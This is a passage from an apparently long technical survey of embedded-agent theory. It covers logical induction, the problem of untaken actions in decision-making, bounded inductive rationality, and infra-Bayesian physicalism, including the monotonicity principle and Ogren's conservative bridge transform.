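Logical induction also handles general laws poorly. One might want a reasoner that sees every instance of a universal statement hold to eventually become certain of the statement. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic comes to believe that the axioms produce no contradiction within any length of proof that a computable function can specify, but its probability that they never produce one stays below 1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approach beliefs that are consistent and open-minded and also generalize fully in this way. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar tension in assigning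 probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. Several natural sets of requirements lead to probabilities that cannot be defined in arithmetic, and the most natural weaker set still rules out computable ones. Logical induction keeps each day's prices computable by requiring full consistency only in the limit.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

An ordinary program calculates the prices, so the formal language can describe them, with sentences such as "the price of $\phi$ on day $n$ is above 0.7". As $n$ grows, the probability of this sentence on day $n$ approaches 1 if the price is above 0.7 by a clear margin, and 0 if it is below by a clear margin. This margin can shrink towards zero over time. A logical inductor therefore learns what it believes, though it may be wrong about any particular sentence on any particular day.

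Self-knowledge of this kind usually leads to paradox. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 0.8". If the price is low, the sentence is true and worth buying. If the price is high, it is false and worth selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) \to 0.8$$

The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no trader can reliably tell which side it is on. To any efficient test, the price appears to have an 80 percent chance of being below 0.8. The liar machine had a similar solution, but there a reflective oracle gives a random answer. Here the price of $\chi_n$ is a definite number, so $\chi_n$ is either true or false. Anyone who calculates the price precisely enough can find out which, and the price then moves to 1 or 0 on later days.

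A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. If it expects its future probability for a sentence to be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, its present probability should be 0.5. Its probability today approaches its expected probability on a chosen later day, for any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out. A further theorem implies, roughly, that

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

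If the reasoner supposes that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 0.95, then under that supposition it already assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.95 or more, even if it currently thinks the sentence is unlikely.

If the later price of the paradoxical sentence "my later price will be below 0.5" is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner should not defer to that price. The exact theorem avoids this problem by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, and the reasoner can still recognize cases where its later self will be wrong.

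This trust is weaker than a proof that one's own reasoning is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent reasoner. It also applies only to the same logical inductor's later prices, not to a successor with a different program.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's universal mixture, the basis of AIXI's predictions, is also called a universal semimeasure. To compare it with a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language. The axioms do not mention these symbols, so they can stand for bits that the reasoner might observe. Let $M(\sigma)$ be the semimeasure's probability for a finite string of bits $\sigma$, and let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ be the price that the logical inductor approaches for the same string. For some constant $C > 0$ and every $\sigma$,

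$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma)$$

No constant makes the reverse inequality hold. The limiting prices give positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, which a universal semimeasure cannot do when used to predict the truth values of a list of sentences.

In the limit, a logical inductor contains as strong a predictor of passive observations as AIXI does, and it can also reason about mathematics. But the theorem applies only to prices after infinitely many days and doesn't guarantee how accurate they are on any given day. The limiting prices are limit computable, like the actions of reflective AIXI.

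A reasoner inside a world needs to combine observation with calculation. The deductive process could output both theorems and observations, such as the bits of a webcam image, and the reasoner would learn about both together. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for later work.

### Slow convergence and wasted computing

Garrabrant and colleagues list three main drawbacks of their algorithm. It uses resources inefficiently, its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear, and it does not choose what to think about. They call its running time "abysmal". It finds prices by trying one set after another, and patterns by going through every polynomial-time trader in turn. They intend it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory, not as a practical tool.

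*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computing power such a reasoner needs for a task. The theorems therefore apply to a reasoner whose resources keep growing and give little guidance to one with fixed computing power and a deadline.

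Logical induction does not cover decisions, including the decision about what to calculate next. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on related sentences. This is a serious omission for an embedded agent, because computing takes time and energy that the agent could use in other ways.

### The problem of untaken actions

An agent built in the obvious way, to take the action with the highest expected utility according to a logical inductor, can fail even when choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

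Suppose the agent has learned that it always takes the five. The price of "I take the ten" might be 0.001, and the price of "I take the ten and get 10 dollars" might be 0.0001. The probability of getting 10 dollars, given that the agent takes the ten, is then

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.001} = 0.1$$

If the alternative is getting nothing, the ten appears to be worth 1 dollar, so the agent takes the five again. Both sentences are false, and both prices are within 0.001 of the correct value of 0, but their ratio is badly wrong, and the agent's decision depends on that ratio. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, points out that the criterion does not guarantee that such an agent ever learns to take the ten, because it cannot observe the results of actions it does not take. His second obstacle is that nobody knows how such an agent could follow the plan it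 would have chosen before it saw the result of a computation.

An agent that asks what would happen if it chose differently may be asking a counterpossible question, which is about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. A fixed program facing a fixed choice has only one possible output, so supposing any other output contradicts the facts about that program. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that embedded agents need a theory of such questions. People often answer them sensibly. In 1993, a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the theorem was proved in 1994, any conclusion could be derived from the assumption that it was false. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give reasonable answers before it proves the assumption false,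 but they have no theorem that guarantees this.

The simplest of several repairs researchers have tried is to have the agent explore by occasionally acting at random, as in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, so that no action has a negligible probability. But *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that this fails when something in the world predicts the agent but cannot predict when the agent will explore.

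In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which always contains 1,000 dollars. If the agent learns from random trials that the predictor cannot foresee, the contents of the closed box do not depend on what the agent does in those trials, so taking both boxes always earns 1,000 dollars more. The agent therefore learns to take both, the predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, and the agent ends up with 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000.

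"An environment for studying counterfactuals" favors early exploration, in which an early and less powerful stage of the logical inductor decides when to explore, so a weak predictor may also foresee the exploration. "Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy" proposed another definition of what would follow from each action, but its author later added a note that it has major flaws.

Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, described a design that gives each trader a possible action as an input. The program sets separate prices for each action and takes the action whose prices imply the highest expected utility. This makes the comparison between actions as well defined as it is for AIXI. But the program keeps only the prices for the action it takes, so experience still does not directly test the traders' predictions about the other actions.

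*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that many different beliefs about untaken actions can be rational, just as different prior probabilities can, as long as they meet a few consistency constraints. It rejects the search for a correct procedure for forming these beliefs. An agent could then prove that it will not take an action and still expect a good result from that action, which would free it from some bad proofs. But an agent that is wrong about the ten could also be perfectly rational and keep taking the five.

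### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a reward only for the option that the agent takes. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In round $t$ it chooses one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

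- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the results must justify rejecting it.

To state the second condition exactly, let $M$ be the set of rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis. The record of the hypothesis up to round $T$ is

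$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

If the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the hypothesis's record over those rounds must fall without limit. The agent therefore cannot reject such a hypothesis without testing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an action, promises a reward, and bids the promised amount, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose the five-dollar bill is worth 0.5, the ten-dollar bill is worth 1, and three hypotheses each start with a wealth of 1. The first recommends the five and promises 0.5. The second also recommends the five but promises 1. The third recommends the ten and promises 0.9.

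| Round | Modest bid | Boastful bid | Bid for the ten | Agent takes | Winner's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Ten | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Ten | 1.2 |

The overclaiming hypothesis loses half its wealth and can no longer win. In the full construction, every hypothesis also receives small allowances whose sum grows without limit, so a failed hypothesis eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds lost to overclaiming.

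Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a BRIA can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it comes to earn at least that much on average. They do not discuss the two bills, but their theorem implies that a BRIA takes the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds. By the same theorem, it learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

The theory also handles choices that logical omniscience makes impossible. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows everything about its own program would know its choice in advance and would always do better by choosing differently, which is a contradiction. A BRIA gets 0 every time it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first. Now suppose one option pays a guaranteed 0.6 and the other pays the value of a remote binary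 digit of π. Ordinary decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. Over many such choices, a BRIA learns to prefer the 0.6 if it cannot predict the digits better than chance.

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each eventually earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. Almost any outcome that meets this minimum is possible. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, they may end up cooperating nearly always or defecting nearly always. Cooperation can last if, for example, both agents test defection in the same rounds. Each then earns only 1 from the test, so the prediction that defecting earns more appears false. The usual kinds of learning agents, which compare their results with what other actions would have earned, always end up defecting.

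A BRIA needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If its hypotheses include everything computable within some time limit, the agent itself needs slightly more time than that, except in trivial cases. AIXI similarly falls outside its own class of hypotheses, but the problem is less serious for a BRIA, because its guarantees do not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world. Oesterheld and colleagues can construct BRIAs in general, though these behave well only in the limit, whereas programs that meet Russell's standard of bounded optimality are usually hard to find.

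The agent also learns only by trying. It aims for the reward of the current round, ignores the effects on later rounds, and must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects. This works for choices that recur every day, like those with the bills and boxes, but it gives no guidance on a choice that comes only once and no protection against a test that destroys the agent.

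Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality remain separate theories. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomizes its actions, but they object to requiring rational agents to randomize. They also leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would make an agent's estimates as consistent with one another as a logical inductor's prices.

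## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent asks which computations the world runs

Logical induction gives a reasoner beliefs about programs it has not had time to run. It does not address which programs the world is running, or where in the world the reasoner is. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that addresses both questions. Its agent knows its own program and looks for evidence that the physical world runs it. Kosoy and Appel needed a kind of belief that leaves some probabilities unspecified to define that evidence.

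### Beliefs judged by their worst case

An ordinary Bayesian belief is a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian belief is a set of them. The set represents uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. For example, suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. It can take a sure 0.4, or bet on heads for a prize of 1. A Bayesian who treats every probability in that range as equally likely values the bet at 0.45 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at 0.3 and takes the sure 0.4.

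*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to handle environments that an agent does not or cannot consider possible when it starts learning. An agent smaller than its world always faces such an environment. Reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem by enlarging the class of hypotheses until it contains the truth. Infra-Bayesianism instead allows incomplete hypotheses, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set of distributions consistent with it.

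In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy and Daniel Filan discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a regular pattern, but the bits on odd days come from a process outside the agent's prior. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses may never learn the pattern on even days, because its errors on odd days distort the weights of all its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even days and leave the odd days unspecified. If the hypothesis is correct, an agent that relies on it gets at least the expected utility the agent calculated. This caution can also lose the agent expected utility, as in the coin example, where it gives up a bet that may have been worth 0.6.

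Applying Bayes's rule to every distribution in the agent's set is the obvious way to learn from observations, but it can make the agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1. Otherwise, the agent hears that it is not yellow and bets on red or black, and a correct bet also pays 1. Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black, because the agent then wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. If the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red.

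The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping track of what the agent would have received in the cases that the observation ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the main step as

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

$\mu$ is a distribution from the set, $\lambda$ is its scale, and $b$ is a running total that starts at 0. $L$ is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for others, and $g$ is the reward. In the urn example, let $p$ be the probability of yellow. After hearing "not yellow", the agent values black at $(2/3 - p) + p = 2/3$. It values red at $1/3 + p$, which is at worst 1/3, so it keeps to its plan. The full rule rescales the values without changing their order. Kosoy credits the economists Itzhak Gilboa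 and David Schmeidler with an equivalent rule.

Aryal and colleagues also built a small infra-Bayesian agent. They measured regret, the gap between the reward of the best policy and the reward the agent gets. In a problem with Knightian uncertainty, their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents, and in Newcomb's problem it took only the closed box. The problems were simple, with no changing state, and the agent doesn't use the physicalist theory.

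### Hypotheses about programs and physics

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory covers two subjects at once:

- **What programs output.** A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program on a list, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four computational universes. Only one of them is correct, but the agent may not know which. Programs that never stop also get an output, which does no harm because the agent can never observe anything that contradicts it.
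- **What the physical world is like.** A physical state $x$ may be the whole history of the world, and $\Phi$ is the set of possible states. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one may describe atoms and another quantum fields.

The hypothesis $\Theta$ is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs $(y, x)$, and it needs to link the two parts. For example, if a computer is about to print a program's output, the number on the screen depends on that output. $\Theta$ needs no bridge rule, which would make it longer, because the agent finds its place in the world by looking for its own program.

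The members of $\Theta$ are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. $\Theta$ contains every mixture of its members, and every version of a member with some of the weight removed. Because of this, the agent can work out what would follow if a program returned 0 by keeping only the contributions that give no weight to any other output. The theory uses losses instead of rewards, so the worst member of a set is the one with the highest expected loss.

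### The bridge transform

In this theory, the world runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on what the program outputs. For example, the world runs a program if output 0 would put a 0 on a screen and output 1 would put a 1 there. If a hypothesis assigns the same distribution over physical states to both outputs, it gives no reason to think the program runs. If the two distributions partly overlap, the program may run with some probability.

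The theory represents the realized computations by a set $I$, which contains every computational universe that the physical facts leave open. The world realizes every computation on the list if $I$ contains only the true universe $y$, and none if $I$ is the whole of $\Gamma$. In an intermediate case with two programs, $I$ can contain just the universe in which both output 0 and the universe in which both output 1. The world then reflects the fact that the outputs match, but not what either output is.

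The bridge transform turns a hypothesis about pairs $(y, x)$ into a belief about triples $(y, I, x)$, and so adds which computations the world realizes. A contribution $\theta$ belongs to the transformed belief $\text{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

- It gives weight only to triples in which $y$ is a member of $I$.
- For every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

$$\text{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi} \; \chi \; (s \times \text{id})_* \, \theta \;\in\; \Theta$$

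From right to left, the formula takes $\theta$ and replaces $y$ with $s(y)$ in every triple. The symbol $\chi$ then deletes the triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $I$, and $\text{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}$ drops $I$. The original hypothesis must already allow the result. This condition checks that the physical facts leave the universes in $I$ open. If they do, swapping one of these universes for another should not produce a combination of outputs and physics that the hypothesis excludes.

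The simplest case has one program and two physical outcomes, A and B. Suppose the agent assigns no probabilities to the program's possible outputs, but knows how likely each outcome is given each output.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Let $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ be the weights that $\theta$ gives to the two outcomes when the program does not run, that is, when $I = \{0, 1\}$. If the function $s$ changes every output to 0, the result has to fit the first row, so $u(A)$ is at most 0.8 and $u(B)$ is at most 0.2. If $s$ changes every output to 1, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7. Both sets of limits apply, so $u(A)$ is at most 0.3 and $u(B)$ is at most 0.2. The probability that the program does not run, $u(A) + u(B)$, is therefore at most 0.5.

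Kosoy and Appel proved that in the one-program case the maximum is exactly

$$1 - d, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x \big| \phi_0(x) - \phi_1(x) \big|$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions over outcomes for the two outputs, and $d$ is the distance between them. Here $d = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. One can picture a world that ignores the program half the time and produces A with probability 0.6. The other half of the time, it runs the program and produces A for output 0 and B for output 1. This world has exactly the probabilities in the table.

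### Why single probability distributions fail

Kosoy has remarked that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program would count as always running. Suppose the agent is certain that a program outputs 0, so its hypothesis gives no weight to output 1. Under the second condition, the hypothesis can give weight to "the program does not run" only if it also allows that weight when every output is changed to 1. Since the hypothesis rules out output 1, that weight must be 0. The world therefore counts as running any program whose output the agent already knows, such as "2 + 2".

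Assigning probabilities to a program's outputs helps only a little. If a program has no effect on physics and the agent gives each of its two possible outputs a probability of 1/2, then by the same calculation the weight on "not run" can be at most 1/2. For twenty such programs with independent outputs, the probability that the physical world reflects nothing about any of them is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. (These numbers follow from the definition, although Kosoy and Appel do not give them.) If the agent instead leaves the probabilities open, it can allow that the world runs none of the programs.

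Averaging hypotheses can also erase information. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp lights up if a program outputs 1, and under another it lights up if the program outputs 0. The world runs the program under both hypotheses. But if the agent averages them equally before applying the transform, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whatever the program outputs, and the world no longer seems to run the program. The agent therefore transforms each hypothesis separately and drops the physical states before averaging the results, weighted by its prior.

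### How the agent scores a policy

The agent's program takes a history as input and returns an action. Filan and Kosoy discuss an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. The agent compares what the world would be like if its program, given the red room as input, returned "lift the left hand" with what it would be like if the program returned "lift the right hand". If the two worlds differ physically, the world runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

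To score a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps the contributions in which its program acts as $\pi$ prescribes and takes the worst expected loss:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{(y, I)} \theta(y, I) \, L(y, I)$$

The maximum is over the contributions in the transformed prior that give weight only to pairs $(y, I)$ consistent with $\pi$. A rule about which memories count as real determines the histories on which the program has to match the policy. The agent chooses the lowest-scoring policy before it receives any observations, so it does not need to update its beliefs later.

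This comparison works only if the agent leaves its own behaviour open. Kosoy and Appel do not discuss the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, but their definitions give a clear result. Suppose taking the five has a loss of 0.5 and taking the ten has a loss of 0.1. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which bill it takes, and its hypothesis correctly describes what follows from each choice, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, and it takes the ten. If the agent is instead certain from the start that it takes the ten, no contribution with any weight is consistent with taking the five. The five then gets a score of 0, the lowest possible, and the agent prefers it. Kosoy calls this kind of false paradise Nirvana and gives it as a second reason why ordinary probability distributions are not enough.

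Like AIXI, the physicalist agent can compare actions because it assigns them no probabilities. It can do without these probabilities because it has Knightian uncertainty about its own program, so it needs no boundary between itself and the world. The agent must still have a correct hypothesis about what follows from each action in its prior and learn to rely on it, because the theory does not supply one.

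### Why value attaches to computations

The loss $L(y, I)$ depends on what programs output and on which facts about them the world realizes, not on the physical state. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so a loss defined on one set would need a translation into all the others. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would need a rule for finding paperclips among quantum fields, which would reintroduce the complexity the theory was meant to remove.

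A physicalist agent that wants paperclips starts from a model of physics in which one can define a paperclip. It wants the world to run computations that simulate this physics with many paperclips. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar case in which the agent wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. A region of the grid's history counts as real if the world runs the computations that lead from the region's earlier cells to its later ones.

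As a result, the agent does not distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Kosoy agreed with Filan that such an agent could not prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one. People who care whether a friend is real or simulated would find this unacceptable. Kosoy suggested that others might find it liberating, because they can decide what matters without first asking what the universe is ultimately made of.

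### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences. In a Cartesian theory, its loss $L(d)$ is a function of $d$, its complete sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed time limit. A physical world may contain several copies of the agent with different experiences, and some may stop before the time limit. Kosoy and Appel define the loss in such a world as

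$$L_{\text{self}}(y, I) = \min_{h \in X} \; \max_{d \,\sqsupseteq\, h} \; L(d)$$

$X$ is the set of histories that the agent experiences, meaning that the world realizes what the agent's program does at every point along them. $d \sqsupseteq h$ means that the complete life $d$ begins with $h$. The formula assigns each history the loss of its worst possible continuation, then takes the lowest of these losses. The best-off copy therefore determines the loss. If a copy's life stops early, the agent counts the missing part as having gone as badly as possible.

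For example, suppose the world contains two copies, and both stop before the time limit.

| Copy | Losses of the complete lives that begin with its history | Worst continuation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent's loss is 0.6. If the second copy lives on and completes the life with a loss of 0.3, the agent's loss falls to 0.3. Adding a third copy with a complete but miserable life, at a loss of 0.95, changes nothing. Adding one with a loss of 0.2 lowers the agent's loss to 0.2. Extending a copy's life or adding another copy never raises the agent's loss. If there is a single copy and it lives until the time limit, the formula gives the ordinary Cartesian loss.

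Kosoy and Appel call this formula somewhat arbitrary, and one could replace its best-off-copy rule with another. But in their original theory, any replacement must also imply that more life and more copies never make things worse.

### The monotonicity principle

This is because the bridge transform limits the realized computations in only one direction. In the one-program case, the program had at most a 0.5 probability of not running, but its probability of running can be as high as 1, whatever the numbers in the table.

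The proof starts with any contribution $\theta$ in $\text{Br}(\Theta)$ and makes some of its sets $I$ smaller while keeping $y$ inside them. A smaller $I$ means that the physical facts rule out more, so the world realizes more computations. The second condition now deletes at least as many triples as before, so the weights stay the same or fall. Since $\Theta$ contains every version of its members with weight removed, the altered contribution also belongs to $\text{Br}(\Theta)$. Repeating this step shrinks every $I$ to the single universe $y$. Every transformed belief therefore allows that the world runs every computation. The highest probability that an agent with a given history is present is thus always 1, so *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* studies the highest probability that such an agent is absent.

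An agent that plans for the worst case cannot act on a wish that some program should not run. Any loss function $L$ leads to the same decisions as

$$L_{\max}(y, I) = \max_{J \subseteq I,\; y \in J} L(y, J)$$

which never increases when the world realizes more computations. Suppose a program simulates a suffering person, and the agent assigns a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it does not. $L_{\max}$ is then 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to prevent the simulation. Kosoy and Appel therefore require loss functions to follow the monotonicity principle, under which realizing more computations never makes an outcome worse.

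Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent may prefer either room, but seeing neither must be at least as bad as seeing one, and seeing one must be at least as bad as seeing both. For any selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of the agent never makes the outcome worse. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about.

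The principle permits terrible trades. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream only by running a simulation of someone being tortured. In the worst case that the agent's beliefs allow, the world already runs an identical simulation somewhere too small to see. Extra copies of an experience don't matter in the theory, so running the simulation again adds no loss. The experience of eating the ice cream exists nowhere else in that worst case, so providing it is a gain, and the agent accepts the trade. Kosoy has replied that planning for the worst leads to this result only when combined with the assumption that any computation might be running somewhere unseen.

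Kosoy and Appel make that assumption because an agent can always replace its description of the world with a more detailed one, and the details may depend on further computations. Kosoy told Filan, for example, that something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great deal of human suffering. A more detailed description should narrow the agent's uncertainty without contradicting its earlier beliefs, but it could contradict a belief that some program definitely does not run.

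### Four responses from Kosoy and Appel

Kosoy and Appel found the principle odd because people can imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing. They offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

Perfect physicalists may have to obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution did not need to make us so, and people took centuries to stop treating minds as special. Describing humans would therefore require a separate theory of Cartesian agents in a physical world. Kosoy later outlined one, in which each hypothesis also includes the actions and observations of one privileged agent, such as a human user. The loss can depend on that agent's experiences without obeying the principle, but the hypothesis again needs a bridge rule for that agent.

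The formalism may be wrong. One could change the transform to keep only the contributions with the fewest realized computations. But Kosoy and Appel objected that beliefs would then no longer narrow properly when an agent learns more, and they expected this to interfere with learning.

People may also doubt that death is the end. No agent has observed its own death, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability for experiences afterwards, and this makes death better than the worst possible outcome. On this view, someone who would rather die than suffer has a prior that leans towards death not being the end. Kosoy and Appel extend this reasoning to unselfish agents, where it is less convincing, because a person who wants to prevent a stranger's suffering does not seem to rely on any belief about what follows the end of the world.

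The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy and Appel thought that the practical damage might be small. An AI that followed a monotonic version of its user's values would go wrong when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then an earlier mistake would probably already have ruined matters. It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, although it would usually have no reason to. In a later review, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

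### Ogren's version without monotonicity

Kosoy eventually found a way to repair the formalism, and Marcus Ogren published a full account of it, with proofs, in April 2025. It starts with a weaker requirement on beliefs. A computationalist hypothesis is a set of contributions over pairs $(y, I)$, without physical states, that meets two conditions:

- It gives weight only to pairs in which $y$ is a member of $I$.
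- If one takes any of its contributions, replaces each $y$ by $s(y)$ for some function $s$, and deletes the pairs in which $s(y)$ is not a member of $I$, the result is also in the set.

Suppose there are three computational universes, and the hypothesis allows universe 1 to be correct while the physical facts leave all three open. It must then also allow universe 2 or universe 3 to be the correct one. An agent cannot be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world has computed it. In Kosoy's interpretation, if the output of one program determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, and two logically equivalent programs either both run or neither does.

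These conditions do not require that the sets $I$ can always shrink, so they allow an agent to be sure that some program is not running. The original theory's beliefs also meet these conditions, but those beliefs must allow for more computations.

Ogren also replaces the bridge transform with a conservative version, which builds such hypotheses from beliefs about programs and physics:

1. Apply the original transform, which Ogren calls liberal.
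2. Keep only the maximal contributions, those in which one cannot enlarge any set $I$ or add any weight without leaving the transformed belief. These contain no realized computations beyond what the hypothesis forces on them.
3. Apply every function $s$ to these contributions, deleting pairs as before, so that the result meets the second condition.
4. Add all mixtures of the results, and all versions with weight removed.

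Suppose again that a program has no effect on physics and the agent leaves its output completely open. Under the liberal transform the program may or may not run, whereas under the conservative transform it does not run. If the program simulates a suffering person, and the loss is 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't, then under the conservative transform the loss depends on whether the agent starts the program, so the agent has a reason not to start it.

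Ogren proved that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and can produce every such hypothesis. Mixtures and intersections of these hypotheses also meet the two conditions. This is some evidence that the definition is natural, though Ogren calls it weak.

The main drawback of the conservative transform is that it loses the property Kosoy and Appel wanted to protect. Ogren gives a counterexample with two computational universes and a single physical state. At first the agent doesn't know which universe is correct. Since the physical state is the same in both, the conservative transform makes the agent certain that the world does not realize the computation. When the agent then narrows its belief to universe 1, it becomes certain that the world does realize the computation. The agent has only removed possibilities, yet it reaches a conclusion that its earlier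 belief ruled out. The liberal transform avoids this because it allows from the start that the computation may be realized.

Kosoy describes the new theory's conservative transform as assuming that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. An agent can gather evidence that a program is running but can never become confident that one is not, because a more detailed description might reveal it. Kosoy expects this to limit any future guarantees about learning. The repair therefore lets an agent care about preventing a computation but gives it no way to check that it has succeeded.

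Without monotonicity, the theory also determines less about selfish agents. Death no longer has to be the worst outcome. The loss could depend on the average copy or the worst-off one, rather than only on the best-off one, and the theory doesn't settle which.

### A test on quantum mechanics

Kosoy told Filan that quantum mechanics is a good test of the theory, because a correct account of observers inside a physical world should clear up the confusion about measurement. In an unfinished proposal, Kosoy gives each measurable quantity its usual probabilities but leaves open the correlations between quantities. Kosoy expected this to reproduce the normal predictions with a single world and, outside unusual experiments, a single copy of the observer.

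*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works out a simple model of an agent with a memory tape. The model does not always match the Copenhagen interpretation exactly, which is the standard view that each measurement has one random result. In some cases, several copies of the agent exist with different observations, so the paper describes the model as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. The model does agree with Copenhagen in a looser sense. The highest probability that no copy of the agent experiences any history in a given set is close to 1 if the set is very unlikely by the standard rules, and close to 0 if it is very likely.

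This is a success for a theory that was not designed for quantum mechanics, though the paper assumes the standard probabilities for each quantity rather than deriving them. Several of its proofs also rely on monotonicity, so Ogren's version would need new ones.

### Open problems

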